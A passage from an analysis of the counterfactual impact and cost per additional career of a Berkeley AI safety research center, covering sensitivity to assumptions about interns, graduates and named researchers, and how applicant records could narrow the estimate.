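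The estimate depends most on the chance that people would have done similar work anyway, which changes it by a factor of about five between the strict and generous readings. The choice of which grants to count changes it by a factor of about three. The interns stayed only briefly, but there are so many of them that they matter more than their short stays suggest. If each counts as a tenth of a career, together they would add 6 careers, more than all 18 graduates do in the middle reading.

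Small changes in the chances matter especially when the chances are already high. Raising everyone's chance by five points, up to a limit of 100%, reduces the strict total from 1.2 to 0.7 and raises the cost to about $25 million. In the generous reading, the same change raises the cost only from $2.8 million to $3.2 million. So a sceptic and an admirer can agree on nearly every fact about these people and still disagree widely on whether the money was well spent.

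There is also the least evidence about the people who add most to the estimate of the center's effect. Toyer and Emmons are given low chances of doing the same work without the center, partly because little is known about what they cared about before Berkeley. If either was already set on safety research before he applied, his contribution to the estimate should shrink, as Filan's does.

The calculation treats all careers as equal, which they aren't. If Shah's work is worth ten ordinary careers, the middle total rises from 3.5 to 7.1 and the cost per additional career falls to $2.5 million. That result depends heavily on how likely he was to have had the same career without the center. Raising that chance from 60% to 90% would push the cost back up to $4.3 million.

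It also leaves out the people who would have filled the gaps, such as whoever OpenAI would have hired instead of Toyer. In the other direction, it omits postdocs, such as Alex Turner, and any effect the center had on what its professors chose to work on. If the center made Dragan even 20% more likely to end up leading safety research at a major company, that might matter more than several of the doctorates.

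CHAI could narrow the range with records it probably still has of the internship candidates its mentors interview and turn down each year. If candidates who just missed an offer went into safety research about as often as those who just got one, the strict reading would be closer to the truth, at least for interns. If those who got offers did so much more often, that would favor the generous reading. Berkeley could make the same comparison for doctoral applicants who named the center and narrowly missed a place, though there would be far fewer of them.
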